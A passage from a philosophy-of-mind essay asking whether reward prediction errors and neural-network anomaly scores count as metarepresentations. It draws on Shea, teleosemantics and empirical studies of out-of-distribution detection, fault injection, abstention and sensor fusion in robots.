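A critic can accept all the neuroscience and still deny that the reward error is a metarepresentation. Shea discusses such deflationary readings, including Joëlle Proust's and Peter Carruthers's work on metacognitive feelings. Critics generally look for a content that is only about the outside world and explains the behaviour just as well. For the reward error, the obvious candidate is "more reward than usual".

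This reading is hard to tell apart from Shea's in a stable environment, because a well-trained expectation is close to the usual reward. The table compares the two readings in three situations. The last two columns show the rat's new expectation, at a learning rate of 0.1, first if the update uses the actual prediction error and then if it uses the excess over the usual reward.

| Expected | Usual | Received | Prediction error | Excess over usual | Update from error | Update from excess |
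|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | +2 | +2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | +2 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | −1 | +1 | 7.9 | 8.1 |

In the second row, the lever has always delivered 6 units, but the rat hasn't learned this yet, so the error is +2 even though the reward is the usual amount. In the third row, the two quantities have opposite signs, and an update based on the excess would move the expectation further from the truth. Dopamine neurons respond to reward relative to the prediction. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* notes that the same reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative one after a large prediction.

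Animals have this mechanism because it helps them when their expectations differ from the usual reward. In those cases, "more than usual" is often false even though the signal is working properly. The critic might answer that such cases are exceptions, and that the signal evolved in animals whose expectations were mostly about right. But when an expectation already matches the usual reward, learning can't improve it, and in the first row the update makes it slightly worse.

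A more careful critic could replace "usual" with an average of the rat's past rewards that gives recent ones more weight, which is what the updating rule computes. "This reward exceeds the weighted average of past rewards by 2" mentions no representation, and it matches the error exactly as long as the expectation comes only from past rewards.

But an expectation also needs a starting value, since on the first press of a new lever there are no past rewards from it to average. At a learning rate of 0.1, the starting value still makes up about 35% of the expectation after ten presses. Noise in the brain can change the expectation too. If the expectation drops from 4 to 3 overnight because of noise, the next reward of 4 produces an error of +1, although the rat's history of rewards hasn't changed. The error moves the expectation back toward 4 because it depends on the current expectation, whatever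 produced it. I think this also defeats the careful version, though less decisively, since the critic can always add the starting value and the noise to the list of things the signal is about. The list then includes everything that determines the expectation, and the items have no other reason to be grouped together.

Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, rejects Shea's view on different grounds. Figdor accepts that prediction errors have a kind of aboutness but classes them as evaluations, which differ from representations in their purpose, operation and norms. If so, a reward error can't be a metarepresentation, because it isn't a representation. Still, a reward error can be wrong in an ordinary way. If noisy neurons signal +3 when the difference is 2, the expectation rises to 4.3 instead of 4.2, and the natural explanation is that the signal overstated the difference. Evaluations can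 also be wrong in this way, as when a surveyor overvalues a house. But an evaluation that can be correct or incorrect about what an expectation represents has the feature that Shea's criterion requires, and whether to call it a representation seems largely a matter of classification.

### From rewards to percepts

Shea's argument concerns expectations of reward, but the robot's percept is a classification of what is ahead. Pain and Mann bring the argument closer to perception by extending it to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain is a hierarchy of models that constantly predict their own input. Each model sends predictions to the one below. When these don't match the input, an error signal travels back up, and the higher model revises itself or passes on any error it can't account for.

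In one example, someone wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. They turn on the light, and the visual input no longer matches what the brain would predict if a figure were there. Prediction errors rise until a different hypothesis, that it is a pile of clothes on a chair, accounts for the input.

Pain and Mann treat the lower model as the sender of the error and the higher model as its consumer. The error's descriptive content is the size of the difference between the earlier prediction and the actual input. Its directive content is to revise the model, or to act on the world so that the prediction comes true. Because the descriptive content concerns what the prediction represented, they class the error as a metarepresentation, and they see no special reason to accept Shea's conclusion for reward errors but not for this error.

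The two cases differ in their evidence. Neuroscientists have recorded reward errors, but Pain and Mann don't regard it as settled that the brain contains predictive hierarchies, and they claim only what the errors would mean if it does. The errors are also about different things. In Shea's case, the error is about a stored estimate, the expectation of 4. In a predictive hierarchy, a model represents many connected causes and probabilities, and the error is about one of the model's predictions, not the model itself.

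They consider the objection that if error signals make a model accurate, the metarepresentation seems to come before the representation it is about, when it should come after. They reply that a model gets its content by resembling the structure of the world, as a map does, and may have some rough structure from birth. Error signals then make the model more accurate, but they don't give it its content.

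This works well for Shea's rat. If all the error signals stopped, the expectation of 4 would still guide the rat's choices and still be an expectation of 4, though nothing would correct it if the lever changed. It works less directly for predictive processing, because the errors there are about predictions, and Pain and Mann's reply concerns models. On their account, a prediction gets its content from how it helps the model below, whose function is at least to minimise prediction error. That risks making the account circular again. But they also hold that minimising error over the long run amounts to representing the world accurately, so they could answer by describing the model's function that way, without mentioning error signals.

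They are also less strict about the content of errors than their main claim suggests. When a rat learns to press a lever, they say, the error has a descriptive relation to the lever as well as to the prediction. In the bedroom example, they give the errors the first-order content "there is a sinister figure". The sender-receiver account permits this, because the whole animal's success depends on levers and intruders. Shea's test of unmediated explanation gives a narrower answer. The presence of a lever doesn't explain why an update helped unless we add that the prediction was wrong about the lever, and by how much. So for the updating process, the metarepresentational content is the better candidate.

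### Reward errors and anomaly scores

The reward error shows that being a single number doesn't rule out an anomaly score as a metarepresentation. The number +2 has no separate parts that stand for the expectation and the reward. It is about the expectation because of how the brain computes it and how the updating process uses it. An anomaly score could in principle get its content the same way.

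The standard scores, however, are quite unlike a reward error. Subtracting an expected reward of 4 from a received reward of 6 makes sense because both numbers represent amounts of reward, and the expectation didn't determine the amount received. The Mahalanobis score also compares two things, but both are lists of activations, and the average for "child" doesn't independently represent what is on the pavement. The score compares representational vehicles, so it would take a separate argument to show that it has a content about the percept. The energy score uses only the classifier's own logits, so it doesn't compare the percept with an outcome either.

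A signal closer to a reward error would need an independent estimate. Suppose the robot's vision system represents the object ahead as 1.1 metres tall, and a laser scanner measures it at 0.6 metres. The difference of −0.5 metres compares two contents in the same units, and it is correct only if the vision system's estimate exceeds the scanner's by 0.5 metres.

*Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* distinguishes signed prediction errors, which indicate whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, from unsigned ones, which reflect only surprise. An anomaly score is more like an unsigned error, because it can be high without indicating what the label should have been. That alone wouldn't stop it from being a metarepresentation, since "the expectation was wrong by 2, in one direction or the other" still concerns the content of an expectation. But it does make the signal less useful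 for correction, because an updating process that received only the number 2 couldn't determine whether to raise or lower the expectation.

The reward error is used to revise the expectation it is about, and the success of those revisions is Shea's main evidence for what the error represents. The robot could likewise use the −0.5 metres to lower its estimate of the height. When the dog in the raincoat sets off the detector, the alarm may stop the robot or call its owner, but it doesn't change the classifier's output, "child".

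## Is the score only one more feature of the input?

Everything that goes into an anomaly score comes from the camera image, so a sceptic can argue that the score describes only the image.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same feature vector. This vector is *h* = *g*(*x*), where *x* is the image and *g* is everything the network does up to that point. The detector applies a second fixed calculation, *a*, to the feature vector, so the score *a*(*g*(*x*)) is a function of the image alone. Contrast, which can be computed from how much the pixels vary in brightness, is also a function of the image, and nobody thinks that a contrast detector represents the robot's percept. The sceptic concludes that the anomaly score also measures a property of the scene, through a more complicated calculation.

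The score is a function of the input, except in the few networks that add randomness when they run. It doesn't follow that the score measures only the scene. Guérin and colleagues' perfect error monitor outputs 1 whenever the network's label differs from the true class. If the network is fixed and the image determines the true class, that output is also a function of the image. The same reasoning would then imply that this monitor measures only the scene, even though it never misses an error, and that any monitor of a deterministic process measures only the input to that process.

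A calculator with an eight-digit display shows "E" when someone multiplies 99,999 by 99,999, because the product has ten digits. Whether the E appears on this calculator depends entirely on which keys the person presses, but it is more natural to read it as a sign that the result is too long for the display than as a sign that the two numbers are large. The same keys produce no E on a calculator with a twelve-digit display.

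A signal's being computable from the image doesn't determine what the signal is about. The label "child", like the score, is a function of the image, but it is about the street.

An output that learned to predict errors can still behave rather like a contrast detector. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, each network had one output for the class of an image and another that learned to estimate the probability that the class was correct. The researchers compared high-contrast, noisy images with low-contrast images that had little noise, choosing the levels so that the networks classified both kinds equally well. Confidence was 0.05 higher for the high-contrast images. In networks whose training images had varied only in contrast, the gap was 0.27, and in networks whose training images had varied only in noise, it reversed. Unlike a contrast detector, which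 would have given the same readings in every case, these outputs used contrast according to how well it had predicted the network's own errors.

### Three candidate contents

Besides "this scene is unusual" and "this percept is unreliable", a high score could mean "this feature vector is far from the stored ones". I will call these the scene reading, the reliability reading and the vehicle reading. (For softmax and energy, the vehicle reading would concern the spacing or the size of the logits.)

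The table shows when a high score would be correct on the scene reading and on the reliability reading. It again uses a wrong label as a proxy for an unreliable percept. A low score would be correct wherever a high score would be incorrect, and vice versa.

| Scene | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An ordinary dog, labelled "dog": mistaken on both readings | An ordinary child beside a bin, labelled "bin": mistaken on the scene reading, correct on the reliability reading |
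| Unfamiliar | A snow-covered dog, labelled "dog": correct on the scene reading, mistaken on the reliability reading | The dog in the raincoat, labelled "child": correct on both readings |

On the vehicle reading, a high Mahalanobis score is correct in all four cells, because the detector did calculate distance from the stored vectors. The score could be mistaken only if the calculation went wrong. The vehicle reading therefore explains the robot's mistakes poorly. If the robot stops for the snow-covered dog and calls its owner for no good reason, it is still true that the feature vector was far from the stored ones. The vehicle reading also would not meet Shea's criterion for a metarepresentation.

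### Do the scores follow novelty or error?

The scene and reliability readings differ on familiar scenes with wrong labels and unfamiliar scenes with correct labels, so it matters how real scores behave in those cases.

*Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) directly tests whether the scores track errors on familiar images. Lee and Kang rejected the images with the highest scores, measured the error rate among the rest, and averaged it over different rejection rates. Compared with rejecting images at random, using the softmax score reduced this average by 67% on CIFAR-100, energy by 54% and Mahalanobis by 23%. On ImageNet the reductions were 38%, 33% and 26%. Two other scores, which measure how spread out the training images are around a new one, did worse than random rejection. So the three standard scores tend to be higher when the network is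 wrong, even on images from the distribution it learned, but this isn't true of every number computed from the features.

A sceptic could answer that the images a network gets wrong are the odder ones within the familiar set. They may often be, but Li and colleagues identified a large group of images that doesn't fit this explanation. Many ImageNet photographs show things from several of its classes at once, and human annotators had recorded which ones do. Networks' predictions were much less certain for these photographs than for other familiar ones. When Li and colleagues compared them with photographs of classes outside ImageNet, scores from logits ranked only about 60% of pairs correctly. Photographs with two nameable things in them aren't rare, but either label is a doubtful choice.

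Li and colleagues also tested 14 image classifiers on images from outside ImageNet. At the usual threshold, softmax, energy and two similar scores missed on average over 60% of these images, and on photographs of striped textures they did about as well as guessing. This is strong evidence that a low score doesn't reliably indicate a familiar scene. But it doesn't support the reliability reading, because none of the available labels was right for these images. The scenes were unusual and the percepts were wrong, so a low score was wrong on both readings.

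The Mahalanobis score misses unusual images partly because it counts too many features. Li and colleagues restricted it to the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular collection of unusual images, which they could find only by using those unusual images. The percentage of pairs ranked correctly rose by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. In another test, they gradually replaced the measured covariance of the familiar features with one that treats every direction alike. As they did so, the statistical model fit familiar images less well, but detection steadily improved. If the score measured how rare an image is, detection should have got worse as the fit did.

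On unfamiliar images with correct labels, *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined pictures of known classes whose style or quality had changed. The change moved some of their scores towards those of unknown classes, as the snow does for the robot's dog.

Li and colleagues got a different result with text. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and that was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. When they gave it pairs from another collection with the same three labels, its uncertainty scores missed over 95% of them, which is no better than chance. The scores therefore failed completely at detecting novelty. But if they are read as representing reliability, low scores were correct to the extent that the model judged the new pairs correctly.

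*TrustLoRA* (2025) describes earlier findings that familiar images a network gets wrong have uncertainty scores very close to those of unknown classes, and that popular out-of-distribution methods make these errors harder to detect. The findings suggest a trade-off between detecting novelty and detecting error. Lee and Kang's results fit this, since energy and Mahalanobis scores, which were proposed as better detectors of unusual inputs, are both worse than softmax at finding errors. On this evidence, all three scores reflect a mixture of novelty and error, and softmax follows error most closely.

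### The same image with a different network

The sceptic's formula *a*(*g*(*x*)) leaves out the weights, θ. The feature vector depends on both the image and θ, so the score is *a*(*g*(*x*, θ)). It looks like a function of the image alone only while θ is fixed.

As an experiment, the robot's owner could show the classifier a stored photograph of an ordinary dog, damage one weight, and show it the photograph again. A contrast detector that works from the pixels must give the same reading both times. If the label changes to "child" and the anomaly score rises, the change in the score can't be due to the scene.

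Engineers have run experiments of this kind because radiation, heat and ageing can corrupt the memory that stores a network's weights. Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used a small classifier with 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Any bit can stick at 0 or at 1, which makes about 17 million possible faults, and they simulated a random sample of 16,609. After each one, they ran the damaged network on test images and compared its labels with those of the intact network. They tested whether the energy score could distinguish outputs whose label had changed from those whose label had not. For random pairs with one output of each kind, the score ranked 93% correctly on CIFAR-10 and 90% on photographs of house numbers. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the unchanged labels, it detected 70% and 65% of the changed ones.

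These figures probably overstate how closely the score tracks the damage. Gavarini and colleagues pooled the results for all the images, some of which are ambiguous. An ambiguous image tends to have high energy even in an intact network, and a small fault is enough to change its label. Part of the 93% may reflect such differences between images. Comparing each image's energy before and after the fault would remove this problem. I doubt these differences account for most of the result, because most faults that change labels are in a few bits that alter a weight enormously, and such faults can change the label of a clear image too.

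They also counted any change of label as a fault to detect, even if the damaged network happened to correct a mistake. Such corrections would have been rare, since the intact network was right more than 95% of the time, but including them means the test measured departures from normal processing rather than strictly errors.

Other detectors learn from examples of damage. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes a separate supervising network built to detect misclassifications caused by faulty weights, which detected single faults with over 90% accuracy. *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2023) compares memory faults with noise, blur and low contrast in the image. Image noise shifted many activations slightly, whereas a memory fault typically made a few activations extremely large. On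 one ImageNet classifier, a monitor that used these patterns caught over 99% of the disturbances that changed the label and was nearly always right about whether the cause was the image or the memory. A network's activations can therefore contain enough information to distinguish an odd scene from faulty processing. A standard anomaly score reduces this information to one number, which can't indicate which of the two has occurred.

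A score can also rise when accuracy falls. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* found this for confidence when it added random noise to the first layer of its networks. When it instead scaled that layer's activations down to a hundredth of their size, the networks still classified images fairly well, but confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These results don't refute the reliability reading, because the confidence outputs were trained before the networks were damaged, and a representation of reliability can be false when conditions change.

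The energy score would fail a simpler test, because shifting all the logits equally changes the energy but not the label. If the robot's owner lowers the constant *b*ₖ of every class by 4, the ordinary child's energy rises to that of the dog in the raincoat. Unless the owner also adjusts the threshold, the detector will flag an ordinary scene and a correct percept.

A score can change even when the image and the network stay the same. Lee and Kang showed this with a simpler relative of the Mahalanobis score, the distance to the nearest class average. They repeatedly resampled the stored training images and recalculated the score for the same new image. On CIFAR-100, the score's standard deviation averaged 0.91 with 25 stored images per class and 0.26 with 400. On the scene and reliability readings, this variation is noise in the detector, but on the vehicle reading, each score is correct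 about a different set of stored vectors.

Researchers have used a similar design on language models, keeping the text the same and altering the model's internal state. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), they add a pattern of activity that stands for some concept at one of ten labelled words in a prompt. The model must give the label of the affected word, or answer "none". In *Latent Introspection* (2026), inserting a concept made the model 21.1 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an insertion, while random noise of the same size, used as a control, added only 0.24 points. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some answers identified the inserted concept before it had affected anything the model wrote, so the model couldn't have inferred it from its own text. These answers depend on which pattern the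 researchers inserted, not just on the size of the disturbance. An anomaly score might rise in response to a similar disturbance, but it couldn't identify the concept.

### What a positive result leaves open

If the score rises when the network is damaged while the image stays the same, the score isn't simply a property of the image. That defeats the sceptic's argument, but it doesn't show that the score is about the percept.

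Almost any measuring instrument would pass the same test. Damage to the robot's range finder can change its voltage, and damage to the classifier can change its label, but both signals are still about the street. A defender of the scene reading can therefore say that the damaged network causes the detector to flag an ordinary dog as unusual, and that the alarm is false.

Something similar seems to happen in brains. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could decline to answer for a small, certain reward. Weak electrical stimulation of a motion-sensitive visual area shifted their choices. It also affected how often they declined, much as a real change in the dots plus a little extra noise would have. The parts of the brain that use the signal apparently responded to the stimulation as they would to a change in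 the scene.

A more informative version of the experiment would compare damage that makes the percept less reliable with damage that doesn't. Gavarini and colleagues came close when they compared faults that changed a label with faults that left it alone. If the score rose only when the damage made the percept less reliable, it would be hard to explain why on the scene reading, since the scene is equally ordinary in both cases.

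Even then, the sceptic could argue that the score represents a relative property of the input. A 30-kilogram parcel may be heavy for one courier and not for another. If the second courier injures their back, the parcel becomes heavy for them too, although its weight hasn't changed. "Heavy for this courier" describes the parcel in relation to the courier's strength and isn't about the courier's thoughts or perceptions. Similarly, "unfamiliar to this network" could describe the street in relation to the network. It would depend on the weights and the training images, as the experiments show the score does, but it would still be first-order.

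I think this is the sceptic's best position, but it has a limit. Whether a parcel is heavy for someone doesn't depend on whether any representation is correct. "A scene of the kind that this network gets wrong" is also relative to the network, but it depends on whether the network's percepts are correct. If the sceptic needs that description to explain the score, the supposedly first-order content already includes the idea of a wrong percept, and there is little left to disagree about. If "unfamiliar to this network" is enough, the score can stay first-order. The snow-covered dog separates the two descriptions, because it is unfamiliar to the network but isn't the kind of scene the network gets wrong.

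### Why correlation leaves the content open

The dispute over the snow-covered dog's high score is an instance of the indeterminacy problem, which Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, and flies are food, so the state that triggers the snap correlates with dark specks, flies and food. If the frog snaps at a black pellet thrown by an experimenter, the state has either correctly represented a dark speck or falsely represented food.

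If the score meant whichever of "unreliable" and "unusual" it matched more often, its meaning could change with the weather even though nothing in the robot had changed. Suppose the score is high 60% of the time both when the robot mislabels a familiar scene and when it correctly labels an unfamiliar one. In July the robot meets 80 mislabelled familiar scenes and 20 correctly labelled unfamiliar ones. The score matches "unreliable" when it is high for the first group, which happens 48 times, and when it is low for the second, which happens 8 times. That makes 56 matches, and the other 44 cases match "unusual". In December snow reverses the sizes of the two groups, and "unusual" gets 56 matches to 44 for "unreliable". Mislabelled unfamiliar scenes and correctly labelled familiar ones don't affect the comparison, because the two readings agree there.

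Worse, a rule that rewards matching favours contents that are hard to get wrong. "The scene is unusual or the percept is unreliable" would beat either reading alone, with 60 matches in each month, and the vehicle reading would beat everything because it matches the score every time.

Many philosophers therefore add a function, so that a signal's content depends on what the signal is for. But according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these theories is that functions are indeterminate too. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel meant the softmax score to catch both errors and unusual images, and Gavarini and colleagues found a new use for the energy score, detecting damaged memory. The same formula can serve different purposes in different systems, so its inventor's purpose doesn't determine what a high score means in the robot.

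## Does the use made of the score settle what it means?

On the sender-receiver account, a signal represents the condition that explains why its consumer succeeds by acting on the signal. If that is right, an engineer could change what an anomaly score means by connecting the detector to a different part of the robot, without changing the formula.

Four hypothetical delivery robots have the same camera, classifier and Mahalanobis detector. The logging robot writes each score to a file. The stopping robot halts when the score is high. The switching robot ignores the camera's label when the score is high and keeps driving using its range sensor. The correcting robot uses high scores to retrain its classifier. Before any retraining, all four compute the same number from the same image.

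### Logging

Nothing in the logging robot consumes the score, so on this account the score has no content there. But if an engineer reads the file every Friday, the engineer may be a consumer. Ruth Millikan's version of the account covers signals between individuals as well as signals inside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of beavers, which splash their tails on the water to warn others, which consume the signal by diving for cover. Diving helps only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger at that place and time.

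The file could get its content in the same way. A high score may mean that the label was wrong if the engineer uses the file to find images the classifier got wrong, or that the scene was odd if the engineer uses it to find funny pictures for the company newsletter. The robot doesn't represent its own percept in either case, because no part of the robot acts on the score.

### Stopping

In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau discusses vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Each call represents the circumstance in which the monkeys' response would be appropriate to their survival. By the same reasoning, the stopping robot's high score represents whatever makes stopping appropriate, which may simply be that going on is dangerous. Floods and street parties are unusual scenes, and the robot should stop for them even if its classifier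 labels everything correctly. Danger is a fact about the street, so given this history the score is first-order.

Stopping could also help by preventing the robot from acting on a wrong label. To test this, an engineer could take 100 occasions when the score was high and replay them in a simulator without the stopping rule. Suppose the label was wrong on 60 of them. If the simulated robot has accidents on 15 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40, the accident rate is one in four either way, so wrong labels don't explain why stopping helped. If all 25 accidents are among the 60, wrong labels do explain it. Two robots running identical code could get different results on this test because they work on different streets.

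The case is clearer for a classifier that abstains, because it withholds a label rather than stopping a vehicle. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) added an abstention rule to a network that classified 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The rule passes doubtful images to a person or a slower model. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to set its threshold, aiming for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the accepted labels would be wrong. One of the scores was entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes. With entropy, the rule accepted 84.82% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with about 7% without abstention.

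All these images came from the same collection as the training data, so unfamiliar kinds of scene can't explain the improvement. Abstaining helps only when it prevents a wrong label, since withholding a right one just wastes someone's time. The rule's success is therefore explained by the label being wrong, which is a fact about a representation.

Gogulapati also tested the distance from an image's feature vector to the average for its predicted class, a simpler measure related to the Mahalanobis score. It rated a randomly chosen wrong label as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one 82% of the time, compared with 92% for entropy. On the consumer-based account, the two scores would mean the same thing when the same abstention rule uses them, though the distance score would be false more often.

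### Switching to another sensor

Suppose the switching robot normally passes close to bins at full speed but gives children plenty of room. It meets a child in a cardboard costume, the classifier outputs "bin", and the score is high. The range sensor can't distinguish a child from a bin, but it detects something 1.1 metres tall. Without a label to rely on, the robot goes round it slowly, leaving a metre of space.

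Switching to the range sensor works because the camera's label, "bin", was wrong. A real bin wrapped in Christmas lights might have been just as odd, but disregarding a correct label would only have delayed the robot by a few seconds. More precisely, the camera's label has to be less trustworthy than the range sensor's reading, since switching doesn't help if both are wrong. That condition concerns whether a percept's content is correct, so a high score here meets Shea's criterion for a metarepresentation.

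A critic can reply that the robot has only learned the rule "in odd scenes, use the range sensor". That rule connects a kind of scene to an action and doesn't mention a percept. People can follow such rules without thinking about their own perception, as a hiker might after learning to hold the handrail in fog.

Shea's test of unmediated explanation counts against this reply. Switching to the range sensor in odd scenes helps only because the camera's labels are often wrong there. If the owner retrains the classifier until it handles costumes perfectly, switching no longer helps, and a robot that keeps learning from results will eventually stop doing it. If damage to the classifier makes it confuse ordinary children with bins, switching will help in ordinary scenes too.

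The critic may answer that this explains why the robot has the rule but not what the signal means. The objection is stronger for a simpler device, such as a car's light sensor that switches the steering from a camera to radar after dark. The switch works because the camera makes more mistakes at night, so the account seems to imply that the light sensor represents the camera's percepts as unreliable.

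That is hard to believe, and a defender has only a partial answer. Suppose the same reading also turns on the headlights and dims the dashboard. Darkness is then the only condition that helps explain all three successes, so the reading means that it is dark. But if the sensor only switches from camera to radar, the defender must either accept the strange result or require more of a metarepresentation, such as that it single out a particular percept.

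Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, provides real examples. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a driving system that locates each object with its camera, with LiDAR (a laser range sensor) or with both. A component called the router chooses among these options using a summary of the whole scene and local evidence from the camera and LiDAR data around the object. The researchers trained the summary to match written descriptions of conditions such as the weather and the time of day.

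In fog, the system scored 69.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, and the best rival scored 61.4. On the ordinary test images, they scored 71.1 and 70.3. The scene summary resembles the critic's rule, but adding it to the local evidence raised accuracy on the ordinary images only from 70.8 to 71.1. The summary may contribute more in bad weather.

When either the camera or LiDAR failed, the router assigned most objects to the other sensor. The rule "in odd scenes, use the range sensor" can't describe this behaviour, because it would select LiDAR even when LiDAR is broken, and a broken sensor doesn't make the scene itself any odder.

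Even so, the router's signal may not be about percepts. During training, Zhao and colleagues degraded or removed one sensor's data and taught the router to choose the other sensor, whether or not the degraded one would have led to a mistake. The condition that best explains why the router learned this behaviour may be that the camera is degraded, which is a fact about equipment.

A fusion method in *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) is a better candidate. It estimates the uncertainty of the camera's features from what the paper calls "representational divergence" and gives unreliable features less weight. Sensor failures lowered its accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and a rival method's by about 5.

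### Correcting the classifier

Unlike a reward prediction error, a high anomaly score doesn't indicate which correction to make, so the correcting robot needs another source for the right answer. Suppose it sends each high-scoring image to a person, who labels it correctly, and the classifier trains on the labeled images overnight.

If the classifier labelled a dog "child", the training corrects a mistake, and the mistake explains why the training helped. But the classifier might also improve by training on a snow-covered dog that it had already labelled correctly, because the next snowy dog may be harder to recognise. Some of the robot's successes would then be explained by wrong labels and others by unfamiliar scenes. The score would have mixed content, which Shea and colleagues' graded measure of functional content allows.

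Some systems adapt during use without a person's help, a process called test-time adaptation. According to *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026), methods built for streams that include unknown classes try to update the network on images from known classes and filter out unreliable or unknown ones. A high anomaly score therefore stops the network from learning from that image. If the network learns from its own labels, excluding the image helps because training on a wrong label would entrench the mistake.

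In *CANDI* (2026), which monitors streams of measurements for anomalies, a high score can trigger learning instead. When the score passes the threshold, CANDI compares the input's internal representation with those of stored false alarms. If they are close enough, it treats the alarm as probably false and adapts a small part of the detector. The closeness to earlier false alarms is the best candidate for a metarepresentation here, since adapting the detector on that basis helps only if the alarm was wrong, while the anomaly score itself can still be about the measurements.

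One signal can also have two consumers in the same system. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasts of quantities such as traffic and electricity use. A model that no longer learns predicts the next 96 steps, and an adapter uses earlier errors to correct its forecasts. A score computed from the same errors drives an alarm that should detect harmful changes in the data. After a lasting change in the data, the adapter adjusted within the length of one forecast. The errors in the corrected forecasts shrank and no longer gave the alarm evidence of the change, although the original model's errors stayed high.

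A low score after such a change is correct for the adapter, because the corrected forecasts are accurate again, but incorrect for the alarm, because the change is still there. If content depends on the consumer, a single score can therefore be true for one part of a system and false for another at the same time.

These results are also a problem for explaining content by success. When the adapter received feedback only as it would in real use, its forecasts were worse than the original model's in 29 of 30 evaluations, so there was hardly any success to explain. If the error signal has any content for this adapter, that content must come from what Han and colleagues designed the adapter to do.

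### Whose function is it?

An engineer chose the robot's formula, connected it to the wheels and set the threshold. If a high score means "this label is unreliable" only because the engineer wanted the robot to ignore unreliable labels, then the meaning seems to belong to the engineer, as the meaning of a knot in a handkerchief belongs to the person who tied it. The explanation may also be circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of where content originally comes from can't rely on functions that depend on intentions, which already have content.

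The charge of circularity applies only to theories that use design to explain all content. A theory can explain the content of the engineer's intentions by evolution and learning, and then use those intentions to explain the content of the robot's signals. Like Pain and Mann, Shea accepts deliberate design as a source of function. In his definition, which Egan quotes, an output is a "task function" of a system only if the system produces it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In addition, either evolution, learning or a contribution to an organism's survival must have stabilised the output, or someone must have intentionally designed the system to produce it. A robot that avoids accidents only on one street at noon would fail the robustness requirement, whatever its engineer intended.

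The engineer's intention also determines less than the objection assumes. It can determine what the robot is for, such as delivering parcels without accidents, but not which condition explains how the score helps the robot do that. An engineer might think the score helps by detecting novelty, and name the variable "novelty", when the robot avoids accidents only because high scores coincide with wrong labels. On Shea's approach, the score would then represent wrong labels.

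An engineer can even let a procedure choose the threshold. Gogulapati fixed up to 21 candidate thresholds for each score in advance and used labelled images to calculate an upper limit on each candidate's error rate. The procedure then kept the threshold that accepted the most images within the permitted error rate. The network's mistakes determined which threshold was kept, so nobody had to decide what entropy means. This is a little like natural selection, although thresholds don't reproduce. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that selection can consist in keeping some variants and discarding others, without any copying.

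The choice between design and selection matters most for a new machine. Suppose an engineer rewires a robot that stops when the score is high, so that it switches sensors instead. The first high score after the change means that the label is untrustworthy if design is enough to give the score that function, but not yet if only past success can do so.

### Adding a score after training or shaping it by training

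Training rewarded the robot's classifier for correct labels, but not for producing feature vectors whose Mahalanobis distance would reveal its mistakes. The engineer added the detector afterwards, and only the engineer's choice of formula, threshold and response fits it to its consumer. That choice is enough to give the detector a function if design counts as a source of function, but a theory that accepts only selection and learning would provide very little basis for assigning it one.

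Training can also shape the signal itself. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (Alam, 2026) combined an underwater camera with sonar to identify objects in a test pool. A small network called a gate set how much each sensor contributed. Alam made the photographs progressively darker, murkier, blurrier and more distorted in colour, but left the sonar data unchanged. He trained one gate only on clean photographs and another of the same design on all five levels of quality.

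The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each class. The last column gives the average weight that the gate trained on all levels assigned to sonar. All figures are percentages.

| Photographs | Camera alone | Gate trained on clean photographs | Gate trained on all levels | Sonar weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.1 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 14.2 |
| Mildly degraded | 65.0 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 13.6 |
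| Moderately degraded | 61.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 17.1 |
| Severely degraded | 49.5 | 50.1 | 64.4 | 29.1 |
| Extremely degraded | 46.1 | 37.5 | 61.5 | 41.3 |

The test set was small, and some accuracies rose when the photographs got slightly worse, so differences of a few points mean little. The 24-point gap between the two gates on the worst photographs is harder to dismiss.

Both gates use the same formula, but only one learned from cases in which the camera was unreliable. Alam didn't give that gate the level of degradation or require it to favour sonar on bad photographs. It presumably learned to do this because it reduced mistakes when the camera's features were misleading. On the consumer-based account, the sonar weight then has a learned function concerning the reliability of another representation. Alam chose the training data and what counted as a mistake, but that doesn't make the function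 Alam's, just as a dog's learned expectations are its own even though a trainer chose what to reward.

It is less clear that the weight describes anything. Alam warns against reading the weights as probabilities that a sensor is reliable. A sonar weight of 41.3% works like an instruction to count the sonar that much and the camera correspondingly less. An instruction to scale a list of activations is about the activations themselves, not what they represent, so the weight is a metarepresentation only if it also describes the camera's reliability.

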